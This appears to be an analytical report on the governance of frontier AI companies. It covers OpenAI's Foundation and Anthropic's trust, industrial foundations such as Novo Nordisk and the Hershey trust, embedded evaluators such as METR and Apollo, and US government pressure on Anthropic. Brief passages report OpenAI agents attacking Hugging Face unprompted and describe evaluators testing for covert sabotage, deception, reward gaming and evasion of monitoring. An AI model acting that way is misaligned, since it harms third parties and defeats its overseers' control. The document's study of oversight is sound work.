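OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, expected it to go public, possibly in 2027. The company has announced no change to the Foundation's rights. In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not amended its charter since the restructuring, and asked it to confirm that Class N and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing.

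If they survive, public investors will not choose any of OpenAI's directors. The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still keep control. It would then resemble Anthropic's trust, with power over the board and no claim on the profits.

Bracy belongs to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, to delay the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI explains these risks to investors. Clear disclosure would serve investors and also the many coalition members who want the nonprofit to put its mission first even when that lowers the share price. Investors who had read that the Foundation might halt a profitable model would find it harder to complain if it did.

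A stock market listing could also weaken the Foundation without changing its legal rights. Employees and executives would hold shares they could sell on any trading day, so a decision to delay a model would cost them money immediately. The pressure that overcame the board in 2023 could return and be stronger.

### Independence compared with Anthropic's trustees

| | OpenAI Foundation's directors | Anthropic's trustees |
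|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the company's board | All but two sit on both | None |
| Financial interest | The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company | No equity |
| Who picks successors | The sitting directors | The sitting trustees, who serve one-year terms |
| Who can sue them over their duties | The attorneys general | The company and some large, long-standing stockholders |
| Who can end the body's powers | The Foundation's own board | The trustees by consent, or others through an override |

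The overlap between the two boards is the Foundation's greatest weakness. Altman and Taylor sit on both, as do David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in July 2026. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to overrule it they would have to reverse decisions they took part in. Whitehead notes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that many of them also joined after Altman's return. Sharing directors gives the Foundation better information than Anthropic's trustees have, but directors who helped plan a product are poorly placed to judge it afresh.

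OpenAI slightly reduced the overlap between its two boards in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, to its board and safety committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. California's text refers to a "current" director, which would exclude a newcomer if read literally, but Delaware's text does not. Christiano brings the technical knowledge that Anthropic's trustees have lacked since he left. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

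Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. Its stake was worth almost $200 billion by September 2026, and it pays for medical research and other charitable work. A director can sincerely believe that a faster launch will fund more cures. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Some directors also have business interests. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

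The Foundation's control is harder to remove, because no vote of investors, founders or employees can take away its Class N stock. But the Foundation's board can give up the stock, and most of the board's members also run the company the Foundation controls. The attorneys general would have 21 days to block that decision.

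## Evidence from trusts and foundations that control companies outside AI

Anthropic's trust elected its first director in 2024, and OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled a for-profit company only since 2019. Outside AI, trusts and foundations have controlled large companies for much longer, in some cases for more than a century. The people who run them do not personally receive the profits on the shares they vote, so their history gives some evidence of how people behave when they elect a company's directors without having a financial stake in it.

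### How an industrial foundation controls a company

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business and usually has that business's survival as its main goal. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) describe these foundations as self-governing entities without owners. Foundations own Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland, but the arrangement is most common in Denmark. According to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*, Danish foundations put profits from their businesses into research and other public causes.

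Founders often set up a foundation when they have no heir able or willing to take over. They give it a controlling block of shares and cannot take them back. The charter typically makes owning the company the foundation's main objective, so later generations of the family cannot sell the company.

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds all the A shares through a holding company, and each carries ten times as many votes as the B shares that investors buy on the stock market. If a foundation owns a fraction c of a company's shares, all of them with ten votes each, its fraction of the votes is

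10c / (10c + 1 − c)

At c = 0.25, that comes to about 77%. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is in roughly this position. It holds a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares and about three-quarters of the votes, so it can decide who fills every board seat that shareholders elect.

A foundation has no shareholders of its own to object if its board does a poor job. In Denmark, a government agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises any foundation with a controlling influence over a company, even if the foundation owns less than half of it.

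### Survival and risk in Danish companies

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012, excluding financial firms and very small ones. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers also compared them separately with large companies and with companies in which a family held at least 5%. The results in this table adjust for size, industry and earnings.

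| Foundation-owned companies' result | Against all others | Against other large companies | Against family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of closing or being taken over in a given year | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Managers leaving after a year without a loss, per 100 companies | 7 fewer | 8 fewer | 3 fewer (weak evidence) |
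| Score for long-term investment, from 0 to 1 | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

The foundation-owned companies had a larger share of equity, the part of a company funded by its owners rather than lenders, so they relied less on debt. That makes a company more likely to survive a bad year. But the foundation-owned companies scored lower than other large companies on long-term investment, a measure that includes research spending and growth in assets.

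Managers of foundation-owned firms lost their extra security after a loss-making year, when about seven more managers left per 100 foundation-owned firms than per 100 family firms. The data do not separate dismissals from resignations, but the pattern is evidence against the idea that owners with no personal profit at stake ignore poor results. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that managers who belong to an owning family may find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives.

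Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of surviving for more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. They did not test whether foundation-owned companies were more profitable. They cite earlier research, including a study of German companies, as evidence that such companies compete successfully with others, but not as evidence that they earn more.

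### Why the survival figures may mislead

A founder might transfer a company to a foundation only after running it for 30 years. If the company fails before then, it is counted as an ordinary company, which makes foundation-owned companies appear to last longer. Thomsen and colleagues address this by looking only at companies that reached age 30. Among these companies, about 80% of the ordinary ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This method removes much of the distortion but not all of it, because some founders wait longer than 30 years. The survival figures also do not adjust for size, and large companies tend to last longer.

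Founders may also choose a foundation because their company is already stable and carefully run, in which case the foundation would be a result of the company's long-term outlook rather than its cause. Thomsen and colleagues accept that such selection is very likely and that their method cannot measure it. They advise against forcing companies to adopt foundation ownership, partly because it suits companies that can fund most of their growth from earnings. The comparison with family companies is probably the fairest, since many family owners also want to keep the business for generations. In that comparison, the difference in closures and takeovers was too small to distinguish from chance.

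The researchers have also received money from the kind of organisation they study. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the project. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) describes a later grant of about 1.05 million Danish kroner to Steen Thomsen. Independent researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on it to design a company, although the funding does not make the results wrong.

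### Hershey's attempted sale in 2002

In 1918 Milton Hershey, who founded the American chocolate company, gave almost everything he owned to a charitable trust that supports a boarding school for poor children. By 2002 the trust owned 32% of the Hershey Company's shares and cast 77% of the votes. Hershey stock made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets. US tax law penalises most foundations that control a company, but the Hershey trust is exempt.

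*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) follows the attempted sale day by day. On 25 July 2002, The Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake. They wanted to diversify the trust's investments, as the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged the previous December.

Local residents and workers feared layoffs and campaigned against the sale. Fisher, who was running for governor, then asked a court to stop it. He conceded that the trust had too much money in one company, but argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust and that this sale would harm the community. A judge issued a temporary injunction on 4 September. He reasoned that a buyer who had paid a high price would probably cut jobs to earn it back.

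The trustees appealed the injunction and kept collecting bids. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. On 17 September, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted 10–7 to reject every bid. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. The appeal court upheld the injunction the next day.

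In November Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would step down, including all seven who had voted to continue the sale. Pennsylvania passed a law that makes it much harder for a charitable trust to sell control of a local company if the attorney general objects. Hershey is still hard to buy. In 2016 its board rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez, which gave up two months later.

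### What the share price can tell us

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate what the failed sale cost. This method compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement one would expect without it. They looked at the previous 100 trading days to see how Hershey's shares usually moved with the wider market, which gave them two constants, λ and φ:

expected return = λ + φ × market return

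abnormal return = actual return − expected return

On the day of the announcement, the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30, an abnormal return of 25.5%. The injunction brought an abnormal return of −4.7%. When the trustees abandoned the sale, the price fell to $65.00, an abnormal return of −11.8%. This fall was smaller than the initial rise partly because investors had already begun to doubt that the sale would happen.

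Klick and Sitkoff calculate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's. These figures look somewhat too high, because Klick and Sitkoff multiplied the abnormal return of 25.5% by the company's value at the end of 25 July, which already included the rise. The same percentage of the previous day's value is about $2.2 billion, and the trust's share is about $700 million. Shares in three of Hershey's competitors also rose unusually that day, and allowing for this reduces the abnormal return to 22.6%. That is still far too large to be an ordinary day's fluctuation.

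The cause is less certain. Klick and Sitkoff blame the trustees, who could have used their votes to make the company's managers carry out the changes investors expected from a new owner, but had not. Investors might also have expected a buyer to overpay. In that case, the trust still lost money by not selling, but much of the $2.7 billion would have come from the buyer's shareholders, and that part would not be a loss to society as a whole.

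A common reply to the study is that a charitable trust does not exist to raise a share price. August Memmi, a supervisor of the township that includes Hershey, told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that if the company went away, "we lose that identity". The judge noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs. More money might not have helped many more children, since the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, even though its endowment had grown.

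A weakness of this reply is that the trust's founding document named the school as its purpose and did not mention jobs or the town. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way on the sale, but calls the attorney general's and courts' handling of the case "outrageous". That distinction seems fair, because the trustees were entitled to consider more than the price, but Fisher asked them to serve people the trust was not set up to serve.

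The local benefit did not last either. Fisher, who lost the election, had claimed in his advertisements that he saved more than 6,000 jobs. In 2007 Hershey announced layoffs, plant closings in the United States and a new factory in Mexico. The chief executive resigned soon afterwards and the trust replaced several of the company's directors, which showed that it could use its votes when it wanted to.

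Fisher's office favoured diversification until voters objected to how the trustees pursued it. An elected attorney general may likewise defend an AI company's safety mission while that is popular, but protect the company's local jobs when the two conflict. That is a risk for anyone who relies on an attorney general to keep a nonprofit faithful to its mission, as the public does with the OpenAI Foundation.

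### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Industrial foundations usually own a large part of the companies they control. If the company does badly, the foundation has less to spend on its causes, which gives its board a reason to monitor the company closely. Dividends can also pay for staff and expert advice. Anthropic's Class T share carries no economic rights, so the Danish results are weak evidence of how its trustees will behave. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of its company, is closer to the Danish model.

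But a financial stake can make the people in control cautious about losing income rather than about harming others. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about the dividends that supported the school that he rationed chocolate and built silos for cocoa beans instead of factories. There is no evidence in this episode that he would have given up a profitable product because it harmed strangers.

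AI companies also need far more outside money. A foundation can keep control for generations if the company funds its growth from its own profits, as Thomsen and colleagues recommend. OpenAI cited investors' wishes when it tried to end its nonprofit's control in 2024, and Anthropic has raised billions of dollars from outside investors. Investors who supply most of an AI company's money have more chances to bargain for changes than shareholders in a brewery that rarely needs to raise money.

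AI companies can also act faster than the Hershey trustees did. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first report of the Hershey sale and the trustees' final vote, which gave residents, a court and rival bidders time to act. An AI company can plan and release a model in less time, and withdrawing it afterwards may come too late.

Most importantly, these foundations were not set up to halt their companies' main products. Drug regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk's medicines are safe enough to sell, so its foundation does not have to. The Danish studies count a company as a success if it survives, borrows little and keeps its managers, all of which it could do while harming the public. A foundation that wants its business to last has good reason to avoid a scandal, but a charter that requires it to preserve the company gives little support to a director who wants to withdraw the product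 that funds the rest of the business.

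## Outside reviewers, evaluators and auditors who hold no votes

Some technology companies have given outsiders a right to see or judge their work, but no say in who runs the company. These outsiders have much less power than a foundation with three-quarters of a company's votes, which can replace its directors. How much they can achieve depends on who appoints and pays them, what they may see, whether the company must act on their findings, and who can end the arrangement.

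### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members. Later accounts describe a single meeting, held in 2015 at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk attended, and by the end of that year he had co-founded a competitor, OpenAI, which gave Google a reason not to show the board anything sensitive. No known term of the deal gave the board power over Google or DeepMind.

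DeepMind's health business was more open. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals, gave them a budget for their own audits and let them publish annual reports. Their findings did not bind DeepMind. The panel closed after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health team.

DeepMind's leaders wanted a more lasting separation from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that they had proposed a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

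DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-off, according to Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, as reported in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree.

The sums help explain why they failed. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, or about $600 million, so Hoffman's pledge would have covered less than two years of losses at that rate. Its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, which also wrote off £1.1 billion that it owed. Google owned the company and had no duty to sell it. The founders could threaten to resign, but they would have left the computers and the research behind. Google had more reason to keep both as AI became central to its products.

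The founders were asking for independence seven years after they had sold the company, whereas Anthropic planned for outside control while investors could still accept or reject the terms.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further than Google and agreed to obey outsiders' rulings on individual posts. Since 2020, its Oversight Board has heard appeals about posts that the company removed or left up. Meta must carry out a ruling within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but can reject.

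Meta funds its Oversight Board through a Delaware purpose trust, the legal form Anthropic later used. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't easily take back what it has given the trust, though it can stop giving more. It picked the board's first co-chairs and chose the other early members with them, and the board has since played the main role in selecting new ones. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for an unwelcome ruling. Board members see the file on each case and can ask Meta questions, which it sometimes declines to answer.

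In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April its Oversight Board complained that the company had acted hastily. The board could order Meta to restore or delete individual posts, but it had no power to block these policy changes, which affected billions of posts.

An AI company would find it harder to copy this compromise. Meta handles so many posts that losing a dispute over one barely affects its business, but a frontier developer releases only a handful of major models a year, and a binding ruling on any of them could cost it billions of dollars.

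### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had built AGI. Under their earlier contract, OpenAI's own board would make that decision, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Under the new agreement, Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

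The panel's verdict would therefore have bound both companies, but only on what they owed each other. The panel had no power to decide whether an AGI system was safe to release. The companies did not publish how they would choose or pay the experts, or what evidence the experts would see.

The panel may now have nothing to decide. It was created by a contract between the two companies, so they could make it irrelevant without anyone else's consent. In April 2026 they revised their agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, subject to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence to the models and products runs until 2032. Neither company is known to have named a panel member, and it is unclear whether the revised agreement still provides for the panel.

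### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different role for outsiders in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

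The later steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Both depend on the first step, because a company that slows down needs some assurance that its competitors are slowing down too. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, because regulators sometimes station staff inside large banks.

Anthropic committed to the first step, access for outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. Sam Altman called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

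On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside reviewer. Companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

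The accord asks for less than Amodei did. Each company can choose its own reviewer, and according to the CNBC report, nobody had settled who would pay the reviewers, how much they would see or whom they would report to. A company could claim to have complied after hiring a firm to read its policies for two weeks.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave company laptops and office space to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They can use internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The company has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on AI risk.

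UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without Anthropic's approval. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Payment is the weakest part of Anthropic's scheme. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against this kind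 of commercial tie. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would avoid the conflict but limit the work to what donors will fund.

Financial auditors have also had conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and the auditor missed or tolerated the fraud that led to Enron's collapse a year later. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors of listed companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no such rule covers AI evaluators.

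The closer access led to its first published result on 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

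That motive is reasonable, since a report that taught competitors how to accelerate would defeat the purpose of pacing. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report. In October, Anthropic had described a short list of redactable categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. The assessment may have run under separate terms, but the two descriptions differ enough that Anthropic ought to explain why.

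### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a particular subject:

- Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
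- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research and METR each have a team of six, so their terms are useful to compare. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe Apollo's terms.

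| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Access to systems | Broadly that of the company's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and models relevant to the agreed claims |
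| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can redact | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell the public about the limits on its work. Both rights are valuable, and the second makes it embarrassing for a company to refuse an evaluator's request, because the evaluator can report the refusal.

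But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week to meet a deadline. Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs, if it has access to them, or ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If Apollo couldn't find the gap and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the engineer said.

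Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised in September. He says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

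Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now scared to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less from people who fear for their jobs.

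### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois law SB 315 requires the developers it covers to undergo outside audits, which they cannot let lapse as they could a contract with METR or Apollo. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and other bills in California and New York, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Making audits mandatory solves only part of the problem. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as listed companies do with accountants, an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The standard also matters, because an auditor who checks a company's conduct against its own safety plan can catch broken commitments but can do little about a plan that is too weak.

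Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compulsory testing of models by qualified outsiders for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

### Is information enough without authority?

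The best argument for evaluators is that the people who already have power over AI companies, such as Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee, often don't know when to use it, because they depend on managers for information. Legislators and the public know even less. Amodei concedes that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) treats this line as the most important in Amodei's essay. Embedded evaluators could compare those reports with what engineers do, checking "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it in a passage quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

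Information can also prompt action by people outside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A state can sue over such incidents only if it knows about them. OpenAI can contest the allegations in court, and independent records would help the court decide whether the state is right.

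Sceptics answer that an evaluator that finds a serious danger two weeks before a launch can only warn people. Managers may disagree with the warning, and the company may redact the details that would persuade anyone else. The evaluator also wants to keep its access. If it embarrasses the company too often, the company may narrow the next contract or hire a competing evaluator with lower standards.

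The scale of the job is another difficulty. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades, he said, whereas METR's team must design its own tests as well as read an enormous volume of internal documents.

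Bank examiners also have legal authority, so Amodei's comparison makes his proposal look stronger than it is. Even legal authority doesn't guarantee that examiners will act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, according to the Fed's review. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses and could demand changes, but they were too slow to use that power.

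The bank's failure supports the sceptics' view that seeing a problem does not fix it. It also suggests that evaluators and people with votes need each other. If METR could take an unredacted warning to Anthropic's trustees without going through management, the trustees would have the evidence and the means to act on it before a launch.

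## Government power over AI companies it does not own

A government can exercise power over an AI company without owning shares in it and, unlike evaluators such as METR, without being invited in. In 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, threatened to make it supply the military on the military's terms, and tried to stop defence contractors from doing business with it.

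### Soft nationalisation

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, gave this kind of control its name. Cheng and Katzke predicted, but did not recommend, that the US government would use one policy lever after another as AI raised more national security concerns, and would take companies over completely only as a last resort. In a reply to a reader, they added that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. For example, the government can order a company to protect a model from foreign spies without taking on the company's payroll, customers and debts.

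It is unclear where nationalisation begins. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes as early stages, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. By that standard, most arms manufacturers have been partly nationalised for decades. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies. It is more useful to ask what each government power can force a company to do.

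### What each power can compel

| Power | What it compels | Who decides | What US courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing, unless the company wants the sale | The agency that is buying | Whether the agency obeyed procurement law and the Constitution |
| Security clearance | Secrecy and vetted staff, for classified work | Security agencies | The procedure, but seldom the judgment |
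| Export controls | A licence, or a halt, before foreigners get access | Mainly the Commerce Department | Mostly constitutional claims |
| Defense Production Act | Accepting government orders ahead of other customers | The president and the agencies he authorises | Whether the order fits the act and the Constitution |
| Release restrictions | Delay or withdrawal of a model | No US agency has a general power of this kind | Depends on the law officials use instead |

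Apart from special cases such as nuclear weapons data, US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they cannot simply declare a private laboratory's research secret. But a company that wants classified work must accept the government's rules, and judges rarely question a decision to refuse a clearance.

US export controls may affect a developer's own staff, because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Congress also exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that ordinarily applies to government agencies.

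Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, a company that wilfully refuses a valid order can be punished by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

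It is unclear whether the act could make a developer remove a restriction from its product. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained without safeguards is a product it has never sold. The government could reply that a supplier cannot avoid a wartime statute by writing its objections into its standard contract.

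The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating model releases. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine the developer if it refuses. US officials who want to stop a release have to rely on a law written for another purpose.

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to tell the company to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national". AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investment analysis that draws on Anthropic's own statements, reports that the company disabled both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Mythos 5 then returned only for some US organisations.

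Government action therefore did lead to the suspension, although the directive covered only foreigners and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic may have had little choice, because an online service cannot easily determine each user's nationality and the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic publicly disputed the basis for the order but obeyed it.

The government took two finished models off the market almost at once, whereas Anthropic's trustees might need months to find a director willing to vote for a delay. But an export rule is meant to keep technology from foreigners, so it gives officials no direct way to deal with a model that would be just as dangerous if Americans used it.

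### The Pentagon's contract terms

The longer dispute was with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy allowed military customers to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

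The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

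Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He had two objections. The first was a warning about his company's own product, Claude, which he thought was not reliable enough to control a lethal weapon without a human. The second was that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The department had more reason to resent the second objection, because it was a judgment about what the law ought to be.

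Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to believe both threats at once, because the department would be treating the company as both essential and too dangerous to use.

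Amodei publicly refused that Thursday. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to WPSU's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

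### The supply-chain designations

On 3 March, after the announcements, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both laws let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual procedure for barring a contractor.

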